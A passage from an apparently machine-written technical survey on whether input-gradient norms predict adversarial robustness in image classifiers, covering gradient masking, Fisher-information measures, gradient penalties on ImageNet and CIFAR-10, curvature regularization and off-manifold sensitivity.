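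The existing attack changed a few pixels at a time, choosing them by the gradients of the scores. It weighted all score changes equally, even those too small to affect the probabilities, and larger scores made this flaw worse. Switching to the gradients of the probabilities did not help, because those had vanished. Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients by dividing the scores by T before the softmax, and made two smaller changes to the attack. The distilled network then assigned their chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, with 36 pixels changed on average. Against an ordinary network, the attack succeeded on 86% of images, with 45 pixels changed on average. They note that this comparison is not quite fair, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network. They also concluded in their fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), that distillation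 does not significantly increase robustness.

The ratio m/g would have been much harder to distort, because a uniform rescaling cancels out of it. The episode is also a reason to be cautious about newer work on temperature. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that training at high temperatures makes networks much more robust to gradient-based attacks, but saturation could also produce that result.

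Croce and Hein found the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its loss gradient was exactly zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD made little progress. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough for PGD to find many more adversarial examples. To remove the dependence on scale, they designed the loss that AutoAttack uses alongside cross-entropy:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

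Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 3, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the loss is −2/3, and it stays −2/3 if every score is multiplied by ten. Across 43 models, changing only the loss in their version of PGD from cross-entropy to this one lowered average robust accuracy from 54.0% to 48.5%.

### Gradient masking without saturation

Saturation is one of several causes of gradient masking. Drawing on work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, Finlay and Oberman list three others: a network may contain steps with no useful derivative, its gradients may be random, or their computation may be numerically unstable. Quantization, which rounds a network's numbers to save memory, is a common example of the first. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains that a rounding function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Taken at face value, the gradient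 norm of a heavily quantized network would therefore suggest near-perfect robustness. But an attacker can build adversarial examples on a full-precision copy and apply them to the quantized network.

Transfer attacks, which are built on one network and used against another, also serve as a test for gradient masking. An attacker with full access to a network's gradients should do at least as well as one who works from a different network. *Fluently Lying* (2026) describes the reverse, where transfer attacks outperform attacks that use the network's own gradients, as the primary sign of masking.

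Another test uses an attack that needs no gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with an attack that estimates slopes from the change in a classifier's output along random directions. PGD was stronger for all but one type of classifier, and the paper concluded that only that type masked its gradients. For most of the classifiers, though, the attack used just 16 random directions per estimate, on images with 784 pixels. An attack that weak could lose to PGD even if a classifier partly masks its gradients, so this result is only modest evidence that the gradients are informative.

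Masking still affects research. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites recent cases involving TRADES (a popular form of adversarial training) and defences that clean images with a diffusion model. It found no single test procedure that covers every setting.

### Small gradients and unstable gradients

A gradient attack can also fail because the gradient keeps changing direction. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient's size and direction separately. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network picks a class partly at random and receives a reward if the choice is correct. They compared these networks with classifiers of the same design trained in the usual supervised way. The results below are for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10.

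| Measure | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss gradient norm at data points | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Loss gradient norm during a PGD attack | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| Cosine between successive attack gradients | about 0.8 | about −0.2 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Accuracy under Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
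| Accuracy on adversarial examples built on the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The network trained with reinforcement learning appears far more robust under PGD, but the other three attacks show almost no benefit, because PGD misses adversarial examples that still exist. In this case the gradient norm at the data points was a better guide than PGD. The norm was only 10% lower for the reinforcement-learning network, which fits the small difference under the stronger attacks.

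The cosines help explain why PGD failed. Zou and colleagues gave it an L2 budget of 7, 14 times the common 0.5, and 250 steps of length 0.3. If every step pointed the same way, PGD would reach the edge of the budget in 24 steps. If the directions were unrelated, it would typically be only √250 × 0.3 ≈ 4.7 from the start after all 250 steps. Successive steps with a negative cosine partly undo each other, which slows the attack further.

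Zou and colleagues also prove a limit on how much PGD can raise the loss. If g₀, g₁, … are the loss gradients along its path, α is the step size and C now limits the curvature of the loss, then after τ steps

$$\text{increase in loss} \le \alpha\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\|g_t\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}C\alpha^2\tau$$

This resembles the second-order bound, which covers every perturbation of a given length, but it applies only to the path that PGD takes. Small gradients along that path do not rule out a different path to a wrong class.

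A stable gradient direction also doesn't show how robust a network is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded PGD attacks on 3,000 clothing images for each of several small networks. Networks adversarially trained with different budgets had similar patterns of gradient alignment but substantially different robust accuracy. The number of steps PGD needed to change the predicted label distinguished these networks more clearly than gradient alignment did.

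### The norm must match the attacker's

Suppose one network has the gradient (5, 0, 0, …), and another has a gradient with 25 entries of size 1 and zeros elsewhere. Both gradients have an L2 norm of 5, so an attacker with an L2 budget gains equally from each. An attacker with an L∞ budget gains five times as much from the second, whose L1 norm is 25. If the attacker may change only one input coordinate, the first network is five times as vulnerable. For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient's L1 norm can be anywhere from 1 to 55 times its L2 norm, so the L2 norm is only a rough measure of vulnerability to L∞ attacks.

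*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on neural operators, networks that predict a whole physical field from its boundary conditions. These networks predicted pressure and flow in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flux at 100 points along a wall. The attacker could change only a few inputs, within realistic limits, and searched for the best changes without using gradients. An attack counted as successful if it produced an error of at least 30%, compared with about 1.5% for all four network designs on unaltered inputs.

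For each input i, Roy and colleagues measured a sensitivity sᵢ, the rate at which the whole predicted field changes with that input. They then computed an effective number of sensitive inputs:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

This is the squared ratio of the L1 norm of the sensitivities to their L2 norm. It is 1 if all the sensitivity lies in one input and 102 if the sensitivity is spread evenly across the inputs.

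If an attacker can change k inputs by equal amounts, the largest effect they can have is, to first order, roughly proportional to the sum of the k largest sensitivities. We can estimate that sum from the published averages by treating the sensitivity as evenly spread over d_eff inputs. The table gives this estimate for k = 3, with sensitivities in thousandths.

| Network | Sum of all sensitivities | d_eff | Estimated sum of the three largest | Attack success with three inputs |
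|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 82 | 4.4 | 56 | 94.5% |
| POD-DeepONet | 31 | 1.0 | 31 | 25.2% |
| NOMAD | 224 | 31.3 | 21 | 22.6% |
| MIMONet | 235 | 31.9 | 22 | 13.1% |

MIMONet has almost three times the total sensitivity of S-DeepONet, but attacks on it succeed about a seventh as often. Ranking the four networks by total sensitivity nearly reverses their actual order of vulnerability, while ranking them by the estimate for three inputs gets the order almost right. Random changes to three inputs of S-DeepONet succeeded only 1% of the time, so its weakness lies in particular inputs rather than general instability.

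The estimate is crude because a 30% error is far too large for a linear approximation to be safe. It also doesn't explain why NOMAD is more vulnerable than MIMONet. Roy and colleagues suggest that NOMAD's design, which multiplies two internal signals, amplifies coordinated changes. They also think POD-DeepONet's errors stay limited because it builds every prediction from 32 fixed patterns.

### A large gradient must persist

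The margin can fall steeply at the data point and then level off before it reaches zero. Suppose the margin after a move of length r in the direction of steepest descent is 2 − tanh(10r). The gradient norm at the data point is then 10, and m/g is 0.2. Since tanh never exceeds 1, the margin never falls below 1, and no perturbation in that direction changes the label.

A limit on curvature rules this out when the gradient is large enough. Along the steepest direction, the margin falls at a rate of at least g − Cs after a distance s. Entesari and colleagues use this to calculate a distance within which an adversarial example must exist:

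$$r_{\text{attack}} = \frac{g - \sqrt{g^2 - 2Cm}}{C}, \qquad \text{provided } g^2 \ge 2Cm$$

With margin m = 2, curvature C = 3 and gradient norm g = 4, the nearest adversarial example lies between 0.43 and 0.67 away, and the estimate m/g is 0.5. For this margin and curvature, the condition holds only if the gradient norm is at least 3.46. With g = 1 it fails, and the formula does not guarantee that an adversarial example exists at any distance.

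In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel prove that convolutional networks with random weights have gradients that are both large and persistent. Their network has a single output, whose sign is the predicted class, so the size of the output plays the role of the margin. For a fixed input, and for some constants a and b, they show that all of the following hold with high probability:

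- The output is at most a in absolute value.
- The L2 norm of the output's gradient is at least b.
- Within a distance of 2a/b, the gradient changes by at most b/3.

We now take a step of length 2a/b along the gradient, in whichever direction brings the output towards zero. The slope along the step is always at least b − b/3 = 2b/3, so the output changes by at least 4a/3. Since this is more than a, the sign flips.

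To show that the gradient is large, Daniely and Mehalel write it as a product of one matrix per layer and the slopes of the activation functions. They prove that no layer is likely to shrink a typical vector by more than a constant factor. Because the number of layers is fixed, the product cannot become very small.

For persistence, they bound the change in the gradient by a product of three terms. One depends on how much each layer can stretch its input, and another on how much the activation slopes change. Both stay below a constant. The third depends on the largest entry of the gradient. As the image gets larger, the gradient spreads over more positions and this entry approaches zero. The change is therefore below b/3 for a large enough image.

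The length of a typical input with d coordinates grows as √d, but the length of the step does not grow with d. The relative size of the perturbation is therefore about 1/√d, and a single gradient step of this size flips the label with probability at least 95%.

The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for it. The theorem also applies only before training. Training increases the margins and can change the curvature, so a large gradient norm in a trained network is a good reason to run an attack but does not prove that the attack will succeed.

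## Do networks with smaller input gradients resist attacks better?

Networks trained to resist attacks have much smaller input gradients than ordinary ones. This is weaker evidence that the gradient norm measures robustness than it seems, because adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and almost any measure of sensitivity would distinguish the two kinds of network. It is harder to show that the norm correctly ranks networks trained in the same way, or that deliberately shrinking it makes a network robust.

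### Six networks on ImageNet

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared publicly released networks on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks were standard and adversarially trained versions of three designs: ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and Swin-B and Swin-L, two sizes of an image transformer. The attacks had an L∞ budget of 4/255, so the matching gradient norm is L1.

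| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean L1 norm of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.4% | 0% | 3,013 |
| Swin-B | Standard | 84.8% | 0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-L | Standard | 86.1% | 0% | 2,408 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% | 57 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.9% | 56.2% | 37 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.5% | 59.6% | 34 |

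For each design, the adversarially trained version has a mean input gradient norm 53 to 104 times smaller than the non-adversarially trained version. The norm also ranks the three robust networks correctly by robustness. But a random ranking of three networks would be correct one time in six, and clean accuracy gives the same ranking.

Among the standard networks, the input gradient norm is of little use for predicting robustness. Swin-L's mean norm is 38% lower than Swin-B's, but AutoAttack succeeded on every image for both at a budget of 4/255, which is too large to reveal any difference between them. Ten-step PGD, a weaker attack, failed on a few images, most often with Swin-B, the network with the largest gradients.

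### What goes into the average

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also split each network's images by whether the ten-step PGD attack succeeded. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, the mean gradient norm was 11 on images where the attack failed and 76 on images where it succeeded. This looks like good evidence that the norm identifies vulnerable images.

However, the second group includes images that the network misclassified before any attack, since the two group means give the overall mean of 37 only if the groups together cover every image. Clean errors make up 23.1% of all images and the whole group 40.8%, so more than half of the "successful attacks" were on images the network had already misclassified. Misclassified images tend to have large loss gradients, because the loss gradient weights the differences between class gradients by the probabilities of the wrong classes. The gap between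 11 and 76 therefore partly reflects whether the network classified the clean images correctly.

The same problem affects comparisons between networks. If the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had Swin-L's mean norm in each group but kept its own share of failures, its overall mean would still be 48, compared with its actual 57 and Swin-L's 34. So most of the difference between the two networks comes from how often they fail, which is what the norm is supposed to predict. A fairer test would use only images that every network classifies correctly, and would divide the margin by the norm of its gradient.

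The standard ResNet-50 is a more extreme case. Ten-step PGD failed on 25 of its images (0.25%). Their mean gradient norm was 0.03, about 100,000 times smaller than the mean for the other images. According to the first-order formula, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 could raise the loss on these images by less than 0.01. AutoAttack nevertheless broke all 25, so their small gradients were a sign that PGD was unreliable, not that the images were safe. PGD probably failed because saturation left it without a useful direction.

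### A measure based on Fisher information

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose a measure that uses the gradients of all the classes instead of only the loss gradient. For an input x with predicted probabilities p₁, …, p_K, they compute the Fisher information matrix

$$F = \sum_k p_k\, g_k g_k^{\top}$$

where g_k is the input gradient of log p_k. If the input moves by a small δ, the predicted probabilities change by about ½ δᵀFδ, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The largest eigenvalue of F therefore shows how far the worst small perturbation of a given L2 length can shift the predictions. Zhang and colleagues average this eigenvalue over images, and a lower average is meant to indicate a more robust network. For CIFAR-10, F has 3,072 rows and columns,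 but its largest eigenvalue equals that of a 10 × 10 matrix, so the computation is manageable.

With two classes, the largest eigenvalue simplifies to

$$\|F(x)\|_2 = p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x m\|_2^2$$

where m is the margin and p the probability of the correct class. The factor p(1 − p) makes the measure vulnerable to saturation, just like the loss gradient. In the earlier example, where multiplying every score by five raises the margin from 2 to 10, the Fisher measure falls by a factor of more than 90. Zhang and colleagues interpret the low values that come with high confidence as a sign of a stable region. Rescaling produces the same low values with no gain in stability.

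They report correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST between the reciprocal of the Fisher measure and a robustness measure based on a Lipschitz constant, which they approximate by the gradient at the data point. These correlations show that two gradient-based quantities agree from image to image, but not how either relates to attack results.

Their comparisons with attacks are more relevant. In one, they trained one ResNet-18 normally and another adversarially, using the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label. The mean Fisher measure was 66% lower for the adversarially trained network, and the attack's success rate fell from 93.6% to 29.6%. Because adversarial training lowers both sensitivity and attack success, comparing these two networks cannot show whether the Fisher measure predicts robustness in other circumstances.

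A second comparison covers four designs, all of which appear to be adversarially trained with the same attack.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Gradient-based Lipschitz estimate | Mean Fisher measure | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.47 | 2.18 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

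The Fisher measure correctly orders five of the six pairs of the four networks for the Carlini–Wagner attack and four for PGD, while guessing would get three right on average. The simpler Lipschitz estimate produces the same ranking, so the Fisher measure's extra computation has no benefit here. Averaging the reciprocal of the Fisher measure reproduces the full Carlini–Wagner order. But that average is 97,686 for VGG16 and 125 for ResNet18, probably because images with near-zero Fisher values dominate it. Zhang and colleagues tested 500 images with 20-step attacks and did not use AutoAttack, so the success rates may be too low.

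The Fisher measure predicts robustness less well across datasets. For a ResNet-18, it was 5.95 on chest X-rays and 1.11 on ImageNet. The lower value should mean that the ImageNet network is more robust, but the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 95% of the ImageNet images and 37% of the X-rays. This is probably because images are closer to the decision boundary when a network has to choose among 1,000 classes, and the measure does not account for that distance.

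### Small gradients on the training images

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues trained far more networks, 1,344 in all, on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, the training method and six other settings. They attacked the networks with ten-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and studied the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus that on the test images. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on the test images.

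Kim and colleagues measured the input gradient norm on the training images and compared it with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two quantities rank every pair of networks the same way and −1 if they rank every pair in opposite ways. The correlation was −0.42, meaning that the network with the larger gradients had the smaller gap in roughly 71% of pairs.

Part of this correlation could be trivial, because an ordinary network has large gradients and almost no robustness on either set of images, and so almost no gap. But the correlation averaged −0.45 among networks trained by the same method, and −0.35 among networks with similar losses on attacked training images. In the latter comparison, it was stronger than for any other measure tested, including several based on margins and on the sharpness of the loss. The relationship also appeared in more than 100 published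 robust networks.

Very small gradients on training images may be a symptom of overfitting. A network can flatten its loss around images it has memorized without doing the same around new ones. This is consistent with what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found: as training proceeds, gradient norms fall on training images and rise on test images. Kim and colleagues conclude that a lower norm is not always better. Their result is mainly a reason to measure the norm on test images. It does not show that large gradients are good, because the gap between training and test robustness can be small even when both are poor.

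### Early gradient penalties

A correlation between small input gradients and robustness doesn't show that small gradients make networks robust. Gradient norm regularization is a more direct test because it reduces the norm without training the network on attacked images.

Lyu, Huang and Liang used gradient penalties against adversarial examples as early as 2015, in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalized the loss gradient in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing their Input Gradients* (2017), much as Drucker and Le Cun had done to improve generalization. Jakubovitz and Giryes instead penalized the Jacobian of the network's outputs in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018).

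Researchers disagree about how well the early penalties worked on large datasets. Finlay and Oberman concluded in 2019 that their penalty scaled to ImageNet and was competitive with adversarial training, while taking a fraction of the training time. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the earlier results, including Finlay and Oberman's, as inconclusive or weak on large datasets. Finlay and Oberman ran their tests before AutoAttack existed, so their figures are hard to compare with later ones.

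### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then ran their own test. They took a pre-trained Swin-B and trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) to minimize

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 adjusts for the scaling of the pixel values. Apart from the weights, the second term is the first-order estimate of how much an attacker with the full budget can raise the loss. For comparison, they trained the same network adversarially, using three-step PGD and a training recipe that was then the state of the art. All the robust accuracies below are under AutoAttack.

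| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

At a budget of 4/255, the gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation. The gap in robust accuracy grew from 0.4 percentage points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255. This would be expected if the slope at the data point matters most for small perturbations, though adversarial training might have done better at 1/255 if it had also used that budget during training. Increasing the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

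A penalty on the loss gradient could produce gradient masking instead of robustness, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks:

- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks broke only another 0.02% of images.
- Attacks with other loss functions broke only another 0.08%.
- Adversarial examples built on the adversarially trained network were less effective than those built on the penalized network itself, leaving accuracies of 63.6% and 54% respectively.
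- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

These results are expected if the gradients are informative. The method also worked on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network and an L∞ budget of 8/255. The gradient penalty gave 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 69.8% and 42.1% for adversarial training. Both networks scored about seven points lower under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD, so the penalty does not seem to have weakened PGD any more than adversarial training did.

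This is the best evidence that a small gradient norm contributes to robustness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient norm, because the penalty also reduced the curvature of the loss. The spectral norm of the loss's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged about a million for the standard Swin-B and 0.79 for the penalized one. Part of the added robustness may therefore come from the lower curvature.

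### Why one-step adversarial training behaves differently

To first order, a gradient penalty and one-step adversarial training do nearly the same thing, but their results diverged in the ImageNet experiments. At epoch 43, the network trained on one-step attacks was only 0.8 points less robust than the penalized one. By epoch 57, its robustness had collapsed. It classified 52% of images correctly under the one-step attack but only 9.8% under 100-step PGD. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting.

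One-step training requires a low loss at only one perturbed point per image, at a corner of the perturbation budget. The network can meet this requirement with a loss that is low at that corner but high between the corner and the image. A penalty on the slope at the data point does not encourage this shape, and the penalized network never collapsed. However, the penalty requires more computation, equivalent to five passes through the network per batch, while one-step training should need four.

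### Direction as well as length

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues noticed that the gradients of robust networks look like the input images. For the standard Swin-B, the size of the loss gradient at each pixel correlated at −0.44 with the strength of the image's edges there (on logarithmic scales). For both robust versions, the correlation was +0.57.

They then trained a network to align the gradient of a class score with a map of the image's edges, without penalizing the gradient's length. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.0%, compared with zero for the standard network, and its clean accuracy was 76.8%. The training may still have shortened the gradients as a side effect, but the result shows that a network can become fairly robust without an explicit limit on the norm. When they applied the method to the loss gradient instead, training failed to align the gradient with the edges and the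 network did not become robust.

### Why smooth activations matter

Swin networks use the GELU activation function, a smooth curve that resembles ReLU but has no corner at zero. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that this smoothness was why their penalty worked where others had struggled. To test this, they replaced every ReLU in a pre-trained ResNet-50 with GELU or with SiLU, another smooth function, and briefly retrained the networks to recover their accuracy. They then trained copies of each version with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training.

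| Activation in ResNet-50 | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth activations added one or two points of robust accuracy under adversarial training, but more than 23 points under the gradient penalty.

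A network with a single hidden neuron shows the reason. Its output is a·φ(wx + b), where φ is the activation function, and its input gradient is a·w·φ′(wx + b). To reduce the size of this gradient, training has to know how it depends on each parameter. Its derivative with respect to b is

$$a\,w\,\varphi''(wx+b)$$

For ReLU, φ′ is either 0 or 1, and φ″ is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. A small change in b can turn the neuron on and make the input gradient jump from 0 to aw, but the derivative of the input gradient with respect to b is zero right up to the jump. With GELU or SiLU, φ″ is positive around zero, so the derivative there predicts how a small change in b will affect the input gradient.

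A ReLU network can still reduce the penalty by shrinking its weights, but this also shrinks the score differences it needs to classify images. That may be why clean accuracy fell to 16.9%. Because the ReLU network failed to train properly, its result doesn't show that small gradients offer less protection in ReLU networks that do train well.

The optimizer matters too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed one that adapts its step size for each parameter, and they had to start from a very low learning rate. Otherwise, performance crashed at the penalty weights needed to rival adversarial training, even with smooth activations. They suggest this may be another reason earlier results were disappointing.

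The smoothest activation is not necessarily the best. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks adversarially with activation functions of adjustable sharpness. One family was

$$\varphi(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

whose second derivative peaks at α/2. SiLU is the case α = 1, with a peak of 0.5, and the function approaches ReLU as α grows. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10, which is much sharper than SiLU. Yu and colleagues argue that a smoother function makes the network less able to represent complex patterns. A sharper one, they argue, makes the loss more sensitive to the weights, which hurts robustness on new images. They ran each setting once and tested only adversarial training. Gradient penalties depend on φ″ directly, so the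 best range for them could be different.

### Equal norms at the data, different robustness nearby

The penalized and adversarially trained Swin-B networks are a good test of how well the input gradient norm measures robustness, because they have the same architecture and differ in robustness by a few points.

| Mean over ImageNet images | Standard | Gradient penalty | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
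| L2 norm of the loss gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Spectral norm of the loss Hessian | about 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Local linearity error, in millionths | 3,550 | 18.6 | 8.2 |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 0% | 51.6% | 56.2% |

The gradient norms are the same to two digits, yet the networks differ by 4.6 points in robust accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network had slightly larger gradients on average than the more strongly penalized network, but was still more robust. The penalized network also had small gradients on many images it misclassified, which lowers its average without improving its robust accuracy.

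To see how the two networks differed, they moved 1,000 images in a straight line towards the end point of a five-step PGD attack and measured the loss along the way. The gradient norm started out similar in both networks and rose considerably in both, but it rose faster in the penalized network because the curvature also increased sharply a short distance from the image. The adversarially trained network had a slightly higher loss very close to the image but a lower one farther out.

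The training objectives explain this, because the gradient penalty controls the slope only at the training images, while adversarial training controls the loss at perturbed points, where the attacker will end up. One can also penalize the gradient at other points. Ten extra epochs with Gaussian noise added to the images raised the penalized network's robust accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%. Applying the penalty at adversarial points for one epoch raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5%. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

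### Penalties on curvature and nonlinearity

Another approach is to penalize the way the loss bends. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues did this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), with a method called CURE. Computing the full Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image would mean more than nine million second derivatives. CURE compares two gradients instead:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$$

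Here h is a small step length, and z is a unit vector in the direction that the fast gradient sign method would take. For the earlier function x₁² + 4x₂ at the point (1.5, 0), a step of h = 0.1 changes the gradient from (3, 4) to about (3.14, 4), and the penalty is 0.02. For a linear function, the penalty is zero no matter how steep it is. CURE therefore makes the gradient at the data point a more reliable guide to how the function behaves nearby, but it doesn't directly make the gradient small.

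Local linearity regularization, from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019), covers both. It uses the same kind of error as Finlay and Oberman's ω(ε), here written γ:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\right|$$

The highest loss an attacker can reach then satisfies

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\le\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

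This inequality is exact, unlike the first-order estimate. In the example, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, the gradient term is 0.7 and γ is 0.01, and an attacker can raise the function by the full 0.71. A plain gradient penalty reduces only the gradient term, so γ can still grow. Qin and colleagues penalize both γ and the slope along the perturbation where the linear approximation is worst. Their method takes more computation because finding γ requires a search over perturbations, much like the inner part of adversarial training.

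Rocamora, Liu and colleagues avoid the search in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting* (2023). They draw two random perturbations η₁ and η₂ within the budget and a random number α between 0 and 1, and penalize the average of

$$\left[\alpha L(x+\eta_1) + (1-\alpha)L(x+\eta_2) - L\big(x+\alpha\eta_1+(1-\alpha)\eta_2\big)\right]^2$$

This quantity, the local linearity error in the table above, is zero for a linear loss. The gradient penalty reduced it by a factor of about 190 without targeting it, and adversarial training reduced it by about 430. Unlike the gradient norm, it ranks the two robust networks correctly, though one pair of networks is not much evidence. Its reliance on random perturbations also limits it as a measure of the worst case.

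### Where gradient penalties stand

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalize the largest L2 norm among the rows of the Jacobian, which is the input gradient norm of the steepest score. Their algorithm uses random vectors to estimate which row is longest, then computes that row's length exactly, without building the whole matrix. They report that image classifiers generalize better with this penalty than with earlier Jacobian penalties, but the greater robustness to attacks they report is in recommender systems.

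Adversarial training still produces the leading results on CIFAR-10. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, lists a top robust accuracy of 73.7%, with 93.7% on clean images. That network is very large and was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. The second entry adds an operation that makes the internal signals of an adversarially trained network sparser. Its robust accuracy was initially 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack that used an approximate gradient for the added operation lowered this to 73.1%.

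These scores are far above the 39.6% that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained with a gradient penalty on CIFAR-10. Most of the difference probably comes from scale, since their much smaller network reached only 42.1% with adversarial training. A fair comparison would train one of the large networks with a gradient penalty, a smooth activation function and the same synthetic images.

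## Why does training leave networks sensitive outside the data manifold?

Training adjusts a network's weights only according to how they affect the loss on the training inputs. If those inputs never vary in some direction, the loss does not depend on how the first layer weights that direction, so gradient descent leaves those weights at their random starting values.

### A linear model in two dimensions

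Take the score f(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y, whose sign gives the predicted class. The training data are the point (1, 0) with target +1 and the point (−1, 0) with target −1, so the data manifold is the horizontal axis. Half the average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2$$

The weight w₂ does not appear in the loss, because y is zero at both points. So gradient descent from the starting weights (0.5, 2) ends at (1, 2).

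The model now fits both points perfectly. Its input gradient is (1, 2), with an L2 norm of 2.24, and the normal part makes up 80% of the squared length. An attacker who stays on the horizontal axis has to move the point (1, 0) by 1 to reach the decision boundary. Moving it straight down takes only 0.5, and the shortest route, along the gradient, takes 0.45.

Weight decay (L2 regularization) adds a penalty of ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss. Each training step of size η then multiplies w₂ by 1 − ηλ. If η and λ are both 0.1, 500 steps shrink w₂ from 2 to 0.013. The penalty also reduces w₁ to 0.91, so the model no longer fits the targets exactly. But the boundary is now almost perpendicular to the data and about 1 away from each point.

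The full gradient norm reflects this improvement, falling from 2.24 to 0.91. The tangent part falls only from 1 to 0.91, so a measure restricted to the manifold would miss most of the improvement.

*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) introduces the problem with linear regression of this kind. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) uses the term "frozen subspace" for the directions in which weights never change, and recommends small starting weights. Directions are frozen there because there are too few training examples. New inputs do vary in those directions, so the starting weights left in them reduce test accuracy. If new inputs lie on the same manifold as the training data, these leftover weights don't affect test accuracy, and only an attack or a gradient measurement will reveal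 them.

### When the data vary slightly

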